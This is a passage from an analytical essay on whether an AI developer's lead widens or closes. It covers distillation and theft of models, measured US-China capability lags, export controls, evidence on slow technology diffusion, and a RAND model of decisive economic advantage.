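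Selling access to a model gives rivals another way to copy it, called distillation. A rival puts a large number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to know how the original was built. Selling access to an AI therefore gives away more than selling searches does, which weakens the reply to Christiano.

American developers have been trying to stop distillation since early 2026. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate against it, the White House has issued a policy memorandum, and both houses of Congress are considering legislation. The Chinese paper objects that American companies are accusing China of theft for using a technique the industry widely accepts. Whether or not that objection is fair, a developer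 cannot distil a model that its rival uses only internally.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Meta rebuilt its AI research around a new team in the summer of 2025, and the Muse Spark model it released the following April scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as the best models of two months earlier. Meta also has many chips, so hiring is only part of the explanation. A developer can limit what departing staff take by sharing each secret with fewer people, but that makes collaboration harder.

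Theft could transfer more at once than any of these. A stolen model works immediately, although the thief may not know how to build the next one. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that a few months was enough time to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the team that wrote it. Another expected AI to speed up this learning too. That seems likely for testing and adjusting code, but less certain for judging which experiment to run next.

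Developers can also release a model's weights, after which anyone can download and run the model and the developer can't recall it. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, leading Chinese models now have licences that barely limit copying or modification. An open-weight release can bring all followers up to the same level at once, but not up to the level of a leader that keeps its best model closed.

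Automated research could make hoarding methods easier. If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people need to know the methods, so rivals have fewer people to hire or bribe. This would strengthen Kokotajlo's case that leaks won't keep up with research. However, AI researchers are also files, so a thief who copied them would get researchers who could improve the methods as well as the methods themselves, which was not possible for spies in the Manhattan Project.

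### How far behind followers are

We can measure how old a leading model is when a follower matches it, even though we can't observe most of this copying directly. Epoch AI and CAISI have done this for general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done it for hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table combines these results with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the GLM models are Chinese and open-weight.

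| Follower | Ability tested | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

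Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open-weight models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

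Differences in test scores can make the gap look smaller still. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3% (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But scores bunch together when a test becomes easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 96% for GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the Chinese model made two and a half times as many errors. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 78% and 44%.

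Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best evidence that Chinese developers have caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and below only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the model had overturned the conventional view that Chinese developers were six to eight months behind.

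Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. It was still better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models were improving quickly from a lower level.

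The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. One possible reason is that American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves rivals with fewer useful answers to train on. If so, a follower that depends on distillation will be weakest in the areas where leaders withhold answers.

Among the leading American developers, second place is much closer to first. On Epoch's index, Google overtook OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and lost the lead to GPT-5.2 after 23 days. Google regained it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. The scores are uncertain by several points, so we can't be sure who was ahead, but the gap was closer to weeks than months. METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic may since have been improving faster than its rivals,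 and unreleased models could change the order again.

### Have the lags widened?

Leading models have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If copying had sped up equally, we would expect lags to have roughly halved. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been 7 months behind American ones on average since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimates of 8 and 6 months in 2026 are close to that average.

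The lag has neither clearly widened nor shrunk in step with faster progress. Seven months now bring almost twice as much progress as they did before April 2024, so a steady lag represents a bigger difference in capability. The record fits a fixed lag better than a shrinking one, but it covers only one doubling in the speed of progress, and the estimates vary by more than the change we are looking for.

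The trend in hacking is especially unclear. UK AISI estimated a gap of 4–7 months, down from the 6–10 months it had measured in 2025. Epoch later estimated 6–7 months, but it used a different set of tests. UK AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

All such measurements of the lag count back to a model that the follower has already matched. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. If leaders have just sped up, the full effect on the measured lag won't appear until their rivals reach the new level.

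### Export controls

Limited access to chips is an obvious reason Chinese developers might trail by months while American ones trail each other by weeks. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also lists limited capital as a constraint, so we can't attribute the whole lag to export controls.

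In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and cited chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. That would not be surprising, because part of the shortage is China's own choice. Egypt Independent reported that Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip but Beijing had yet to clear imports. Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap because American restrictions also limited their production.

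Despite the controls, Chinese developers have come close to American models with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 the previous August. Some of the saving may have come from distillation, and the comparison excludes computing power used for experiments, but the result shows that better methods can make up for much of a hardware shortage.

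The scarcity of chips has also affected how Chinese developers share their work. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes China as partly constrained by chip controls and organised around open development and rapid deployment. This openness helps Chinese firms learn from one another, but American developers can study the same models while revealing much less about their own. A barrier that slows followers can therefore also give the leader more ideas to use.

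A shortage of chips would probably matter more in a fast takeoff than it does today. A follower can now compensate with clever researchers, but once AI does most of the research, chips will determine how much research a developer can do. Building a chip plant takes years, compared with hours for copying a better model. The follower's lag in hardware would therefore stay nearly fixed while software progress sped up, so the leader's advantage in capability would grow.

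In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models may be as much as nine months behind in late 2026, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That is only slightly more than the gap CAISI measured in April, but the two restrictions together could be more effective than either alone. Distillation lets a developer skip some of the research it lacks the chips to do, so restricting it makes the chip shortage a greater handicap.

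China could also restrict exports of its own AI technology, which would make it harder for foreign developers to copy unpublished Chinese methods. They could still distil any model that Chinese companies offered online, and keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

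## Why better methods spread slowly through firms and institutions

AI developers tend to match one another within months, but in most other industries, efficient and inefficient firms operate side by side for decades, even when the better methods are well known. This is puzzling if small advantages compound freely, because the most efficient firm in each industry should then reinvest its extra profit, grow faster than its rivals and soon take over the whole market.

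### How long it takes to win a market

Better methods spread slowly partly because the firms that use them take time to gain market share. A firm with a 10% share sells one-ninth as much as all its rivals combined. To reach a 50% share, it has to raise that ratio ninefold, which takes ln(9)/g years if the ratio grows at a continuously compounded rate of g a year.

| Yearly growth in the odds | From a 10% share to 50% | From a 10% share to 90% |
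|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 years | 88 years |
| 20% | 11 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |

The ratio of a firm's sales to its rivals' combined sales grows at the difference between their growth rates. Suppose a firm's costs are lower than its rivals' by 5% of sales. If it spent the whole saving on expansion and needed a dollar of new capital for each extra dollar of annual sales, it could grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than they do. It would still take 44 years to go from a tenth of the market to half, and customers might have stopped buying the product by then.

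But real differences between firms are often much larger than 5%. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews research on why firms in the same industry differ so much. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is more than five.

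Better methods may not explain the whole gap in efficiency between plants. Researchers usually measure a plant's output by its revenue, so a plant that can charge high prices because it has little competition will look efficient. Unusually skilled staff can have the same effect if the data don't record their skills. Syverson thinks the differences are usually too large for these errors to explain.

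Productivity advantages also fade. The studies in the review suggest that a producer keeps roughly 60–80% of its advantage from one year to the next. If a firm starts out growing 5% a year faster than its rivals and loses 30% of that advantage every year, its share will rise from 10% to only 11.6%. If it starts out growing 50% a year faster, its share will rise to 37%. Measurement errors make advantages look less lasting than they are, so these figures are probably a little low.

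Syverson's model gives another reason why the best firm doesn't take the whole market. As a firm expands, its costs per unit may rise, and it has to win over customers who prefer something about a rival's product. A restaurant that cooks twice as efficiently as its neighbours still can't serve people on the other side of the country, or people who want a different kind of food. Higher productivity lets a firm grow larger before it reaches these limits.

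Efficiency still matters. In almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied, more productive firms are more likely to survive. Sales also shift towards them, but slowly enough that badly run firms can last a long time.

### A profitable method that nobody used

Badly run firms often don't copy better ones, even when the methods are cheap and well known. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested why by offering free management consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms and comparing the results with a control group. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2011 and included 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*.

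The control plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, while the others also got help fixing them. This help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and annual profit by about $325,000, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary. The help would have cost around $250,000 at market prices, so it would have paid for itself in less than a year.

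The practices were ordinary ones, such as recording defects, tracking how long machines stood idle and holding daily meetings. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that owners had not adopted them before because they did not believe the simplest practices would raise profits and had often never heard of the others. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, but it fits the behaviour of the control plants, which typically did not adopt the more complex practices even after the consultants had diagnosed their problems.

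Competition had not removed the badly run firms. Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time kept better-run firms from expanding, since a firm can open only as many plants as its managers can supervise. The firms that received help opened more plants within three years.

We can't infer from seventeen firms in one industry how much a well-run company could still gain. But the experiment shows how a better method can give a firm a lasting advantage without making it dominant. Rivals were slow to copy the better methods, but the firms that had them were also slow to expand. An AI that could manage a hundredth plant as well as the first would weaken the limit on expansion, which is a large part of why efficient firms stay small.

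### When the best firms do pull ahead

Some industries have moved in that direction largely without AI. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argued that globalisation and new technology had pushed sales towards the most productive firms. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' average share of an industry's sales rose from about 15% to about 30% in American retail, and from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing.

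This is the best evidence against the idea that markets always keep leaders small, but it also indicates how slowly leaders grow. The retail figures imply that the leaders' odds grew by about 3% a year, and the manufacturing figures imply less than 1%. Both sets of figures describe four firms combined, and these may not have been the same four firms at the beginning and the end.

An AI company could grow faster than a shop or a textile mill, because it can serve another customer without opening another building. It still needs chips to run its models, and its customers still have to change how they work.

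### How long technologies take to spread

The longest records of adoption come from comparisons between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years.

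The 45-year figure does not apply directly to AI. It is an average over rich and poor countries, including some that adopted a technology generations after the leaders did. The lag has also become shorter for newer technologies. In most of the world, anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT soon after its release, so by this measure AI has hardly any lag.

Countries also differ in how much they use a technology after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged over two centuries, while intensity of use diverged. In the working paper, they estimate that intensity in developing economies is about half the level in advanced ones. A country can therefore obtain a technology quickly and still fall further behind those that use it more.

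Electricity is the standard example of the delay between a technology's arrival and its full use. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1989, the economic historian Paul David compared computers to electricity in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

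Factory layout caused most of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and shafts and belts carried its power to every machine. As the History News Network explains, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the shafts, the belts and the building, and so gained little.

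The large gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one without stopping the rest. But this required different buildings, training and ways of organising production, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, when the new kind of factory spread. These factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

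Electric motors spread well before their main benefits did. In 1900, a factory owner would have gained very little from having better motors than anyone else. The first owner to work out the new factory layout would have had an advantage that rivals could copy only by rebuilding.

### Learning, liability and procurement

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to arrive over decades.

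Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model speeds up the first stage, but most of the later limits lie outside the model, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, although they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

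Learning is one of these limits. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, even though the models were much better at hard problems. Use increased when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so the main obstacle seems to have been that people did not know when to switch.

Many people can adopt a tool but use it very little. An essay quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

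Liability slows adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if that tool is excellent. Doctors also remain responsible for their decisions, and about 12% of them asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% a year earlier.

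Public institutions can be even slower. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs of not modernising are enormous and well known. An agency replacing such a system has to secure the money, choose a supplier, prove that the new equipment is safe and switch over while aircraft are flying, and better software shortens few of these steps.

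Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI does well, leaving bottlenecks elsewhere. In law, for example, they think AI fuels an arms race that makes lawyers on both sides more productive but benefits society little. This is a good reason to expect modest effects on the economy, but it doesn't rule out a private advantage, because if only one side has the better system, it may well win more cases.

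### Regulation and vested interests

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that better AI makes the remaining obstacles matter more. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the regulator approves drugs at the same rate as before, new drugs will not reach patients any sooner, as with the vaccines that take a day to design.

Cowen extends this to ordinary offices with the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the worst performer determines how well the whole team does. Once AI is better than the people it works with, the people become the weakest part of the team. Improving the AI further then does little for the team's results, so customers may not notice that a developer's model is 5% better.

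Spending patterns can also limit the effect of efficiency gains. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can help produce and half on things it can't, such as haircuts. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and people keep buying the two in the same proportions, the second half will take up 91% of their spending, and further gains in the first half will hardly matter. Economists call this the cost disease, and Cowen expects it to get worse as AI improves, because a large part of the economy is already slow-moving and dependent on government.

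Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%. After thirty years, that increase would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a paper by the economist Charles Jones that also uses the O-ring idea and reaches a similar conclusion about the next decade or two.

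Cowen's weakest argument is that American growth has usually stayed close to 2% a year, even as railways, electricity and computers spread. None of those technologies could do most of the mental work in an economy, so they offer only limited evidence about one that might. Cowen admits he can't explain why growth has been so smooth.

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, reached a similar view in 2023 after reviewing the economy sector by sector. In housing, the main problem is rules about what people may build and where. Energy projects face years of permits, lawsuits and local opposition. The cost per patient of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. Dourado did not see how a better model would fix any of these problems.

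Some obstacles exist because somebody benefits from them. Dourado expected the internet to break the hold of American estate agents, since buyers could now find houses themselves, but in 2023 agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. The government also opposed cutting even one person from freight train crews. Dourado thought this protected unnecessary jobs. People who would lose from a new technology are often better organised and have more at stake than the many who would each gain a little.

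Dourado expected AI to transform media, where almost nobody needs permission to publish, but media makes up only about 2% of world output. That share is still more than two trillion dollars a year, so a technology can add less to the whole economy than economists hoped and still make one of its owners extremely rich.

### Missing ability or slow institutions

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects most of this. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for AI models still lacking the abilities they needed to be widely useful outside coding. In his view, the models were good at tests but could not learn on the job, and nearly every job depends on details that workers learn by doing it.

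Patel borrows a comparison between AIs and skilled immigrants from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants arrive without knowing a country's firms or habits, yet employers put them to work almost immediately, and nobody has to redesign the economy first. If an AI could really do what such a person does, employers could put it to work even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because good candidates are hard to recognise, whereas a company that has tried one copy of an AI knows what it will get from the next.

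This is a strong reply to the argument from factory redesign. Owners had to rebuild for electric motors because a motor can't adapt to a factory. An AI that could take over a job as it stands would require much less rebuilding, at least at first. The comparison is weaker for regulated work. Even a highly skilled immigrant surgeon can't start operating the week after arriving, because hospitals and licensing boards have to check their qualifications. An employer also knows whom to hold responsible when a person makes a mistake.

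AI could also do much of the work of introducing AI, such as rewriting a company's old software, connecting systems that don't work together and teaching staff as they work. The Indian experiment suggests that such help can matter more than advice, because plants that received only a diagnosis didn't adopt the harder practices. If an AI could provide months of help for far less than $250,000, many more firms could afford it, though their owners would still have to believe it was worth trying.

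Bottlenecks may also attract effort. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticises a growth model in which new ideas improve every task in the economy according to a fixed pattern. Companies would have strong incentives to work on whatever was holding them back. If drug discovery became ten times as fast, a quicker way of running trials would be worth much more. Companies can shorten delays in recruiting patients or processing data, but some trials last for years because researchers need to see what happens to the patients.

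New firms can also get around slow institutions. Second Thoughts suggests that startups, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws. A startup has no old software to replace and no staff to retrain, but it would start from a very small base. If a firm has 1% of a market, and the ratio of its share to its rivals' combined share grows by 50% a year, it needs about eleven years to reach half the market. If that ratio doubles every year, it needs between six and seven.

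Those times are short compared with electrification but long compared with a takeoff that lasts months. Startups may avoid retraining, redesign and most internal opposition, but a new drug company still faces the same regulator as an old one, and a new medical service still has to win the trust of patients and insurers.

### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

The surveys offer support for both sides. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026, last updated in November) reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly nine in ten of those users used it every week, but only about a quarter of them, or roughly 15% of the population, used it every day.

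Firms have adopted AI widely too, but not deeply. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of the firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

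According to Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), 88% of organisations used AI, but in nearly every business function, fewer than one in ten used AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes measurable gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence of gains across whole economies.

The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain works out to just under half a percentage point a year, which is close to Cowen's guess. However, his figure is for the growth of the whole economy, and the executives' predicted output gain is only about a quarter of a point a year.

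In surveys from May to July 2026, the Stanford lab found that only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Firms in most of the countries surveyed expected to use generative AI less. Regulation and retraining don't easily explain this expected decline, because these firms had already started using generative AI. It fits Patel's view better, since people tend to give up tools that don't help them enough.

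We should be careful with such forecasts, however, because executives predict only for their own firms, which leaves out companies that don't exist yet. If new firms make the best use of AI, as they might if old ones have to rebuild, the survey will miss much of the effect. The models have also improved considerably since those executives answered.

Patel's own test is AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects employers to spend trillions on any AI that can replace them. In December 2025, he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, which leaves a gap of two to three orders of magnitude.

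Revenue on this scale counts against the view that institutions can absorb AI only over decades, since customers had clearly found ways to buy a lot of it quickly. But the revenue figures and the executives' answers can both be right if a minority of heavy users, such as software companies, account for most of the spending. Spending can then rise this fast without much change at most firms.

AI has spread fastest in coding, but that can't settle the argument because both sides can explain it. Models are unusually good at coding, as Patel would expect, but coding also has few of the usual obstacles, since programmers can test the results immediately and rarely need a regulator's approval. Work where AI is very good but the obstacles are high, such as reading medical scans, would be better evidence. If hospitals quickly hand over such work once the models are reliable, Patel is mostly right,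 but if they continue to wait for years, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right.

The "thinking" models already provide a small test of this kind. Hardly anyone used their ability until a change to the product increased use, with no change in laws or organisations. So missing ability can't fully explain slow adoption, but some of the friction was much easier to remove than the history of electricity would suggest.

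Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while the typical executive in the survey used AI for an hour and a half a week. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's work suits AI unusually well. But an AI developer can use a 5% better method the same week, while a customer who buys the resulting model may need years to reorganise around it.

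## A model of when a lead widens and when it closes

A leader may pull ahead in research while its customers take years to reorganise, and rivals may copy its methods but lack the chips to use them. The economist Tobias Sytsma built a model for RAND that combines these forces. It describes two economies, a leader and a follower, when AI can do any job a person can. The leader may be ahead in technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Depending on a few parameters, these gaps either close or make one another wider.

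RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback among AI capability, deployment and investment makes an early lead reinforce itself. Gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. A first-mover advantage, by contrast, is only a temporary head start. Whether a head start, large or small, fades or becomes decisive depends on the feedback. The term describes economic capacity, so it doesn't imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone.

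### The equations

The model has three gaps between the leader and the follower, in technology quality (Δx), deployment (Δz) and hardware capacity (Δh). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.05 is a lead of about 5%, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a 100-fold lead. Deployment measures how much AI labour an economy adds to its human labour, adjusted for how productive each AI is. An economy with one AI worker per person, each as productive as a person, has twice the labour it would have without AI.

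The technology gap changes each year according to

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

The leader gains φ a year during its head start. The term λxΔx is how the technology gap affects its own growth. If rivals copy the leader faster than its better AI helps it build still better AI, λx is negative and this term closes the gap. At −0.14, for example, it would halve the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens by itself. The last term represents what the leader learns from use, as an economy that runs more AI collects more data and experience. AI counts only if the leader has the hardware to run it, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

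For deployment, the equation is

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

ξ is the leader's head start in deployment, and ρ is how strongly improvements in technology widen its use. As the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too, the gap closes at a rate set by λz, which is always negative. If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the hardware shortage narrows it with strength τ.

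Hardware follows

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

where ψ is again a head start, μ is how strongly higher income (Δy) turns into more hardware, and λh is negative because the follower also builds chip plants and data centres.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, which RAND sets at 0.3. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the capital gap soon equals Δx + Δz, and so does the income gap. A leader with a twofold advantage in both technology and deployment then has four times the follower's income. If capital adjusts slowly, Δκ moves towards Δy at a rate δ of 7–12% a year. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in the income equation, because AI can't produce anything without hardware to run it.

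The table lists the numbers that control the feedback, the range RAND considered for each, and their values in RAND's "stable gap" example.

| Symbol | What it controls | Range | "Stable gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | Deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | Hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
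| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | Wider use of better technology | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | Investment of income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | Drag from scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

### With ample hardware

When the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If the leader also has all the hardware it needs and λx is positive, the technology gap widens even without any contribution from deployment. RAND calls this case an intelligence explosion.

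If λx is negative, the lead can still widen through what RAND calls a development flywheel. Better technology adds ρΔx a year to the deployment gap, while adoption by the follower removes −λzΔz. The two cancel when the deployment gap is ρΔx/(−λz). A deployment gap of that size adds βρΔx/(−λz) a year to the technology gap through learning, while copying removes −λxΔx. Learning therefore wins if

βρ > λx × λz

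Both numbers on the right are negative, so their product is positive. The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to deployment and back, and the right side is the strength of copying and saturation.

In the "stable gap" example, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, and λx × λz is only 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225. So with ample hardware the lead would widen, even though each gap would close on its own. The logarithmic gap would eventually grow by about 13% a year. A 5% lead in income would take about 20 years to become twofold, but only about 14 more to become 100-fold.

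Deployment friction and imitation friction appear on opposite sides of this test. Suppose strict regulation of AI products, a form of deployment friction, cut ρ from 0.4 to 0.1. βρ would fall to 0.02, and the lead would close. If secrecy, a form of imitation friction, then halved the rate of copying, λx × λz would fall to about 0.011 and the lead would widen again.

### With scarce hardware

A hardware shortage stops the flywheel, because the leader can't learn from additional AI that it lacks the hardware to run. It then has to spend its income on hardware, run more AI on it, and learn from the results. RAND calls this loop a hardware moat.

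With fast capital, the leader's higher income adds μ(Δx + Δh) a year to the hardware gap, while construction by the follower removes −λhΔh. The hardware gap settles at μΔx/(−(λh + μ)). Multiplying it by β gives the yearly gain from learning, which exceeds the loss from copying if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

For the "stable gap," the left side is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and the right side is −0.15 × −0.10, or 0.015. The lead therefore closes, but slowly. The logarithmic gap would take about 32 years to halve, so "stable" describes it better over 20 years than over a century.

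In this example, hardware would become scarce even if it were plentiful at first. The hardware gap would grow to only about 30% of the size of the deployment gap, so the leader would soon run out of machines. But the result is close to the threshold, and the lead would widen if μ rose from 0.05 to above 0.064. On RAND's scale, that is roughly equivalent to raising investment in AI infrastructure from 5% to 6.5% of an economy's output.

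Scarce hardware can't reverse an intelligence explosion in the model. With λx above zero and the other parameters within RAND's ranges, the right-hand side of the test is never positive, so the lead eventually widens.

Slow capital adjustment delays this process but doesn't prevent it. If technology and deployment together make the leader twice as productive, its income is at first only about 1.6 times the follower's, and half of the remaining adjustment takes around ten years. The thresholds stay the same whether hardware is ample or scarce. A follower gets more time to catch up, but the gap keeps growing if it doesn't use that time.

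### The simulations

The true values of most of these numbers are unknown, so RAND drew them at random from their ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader got a head start that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital was either fast or slow. RAND counted an outcome as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending.

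| Head start | Capital | Lead closes | Lead widens, but less than 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

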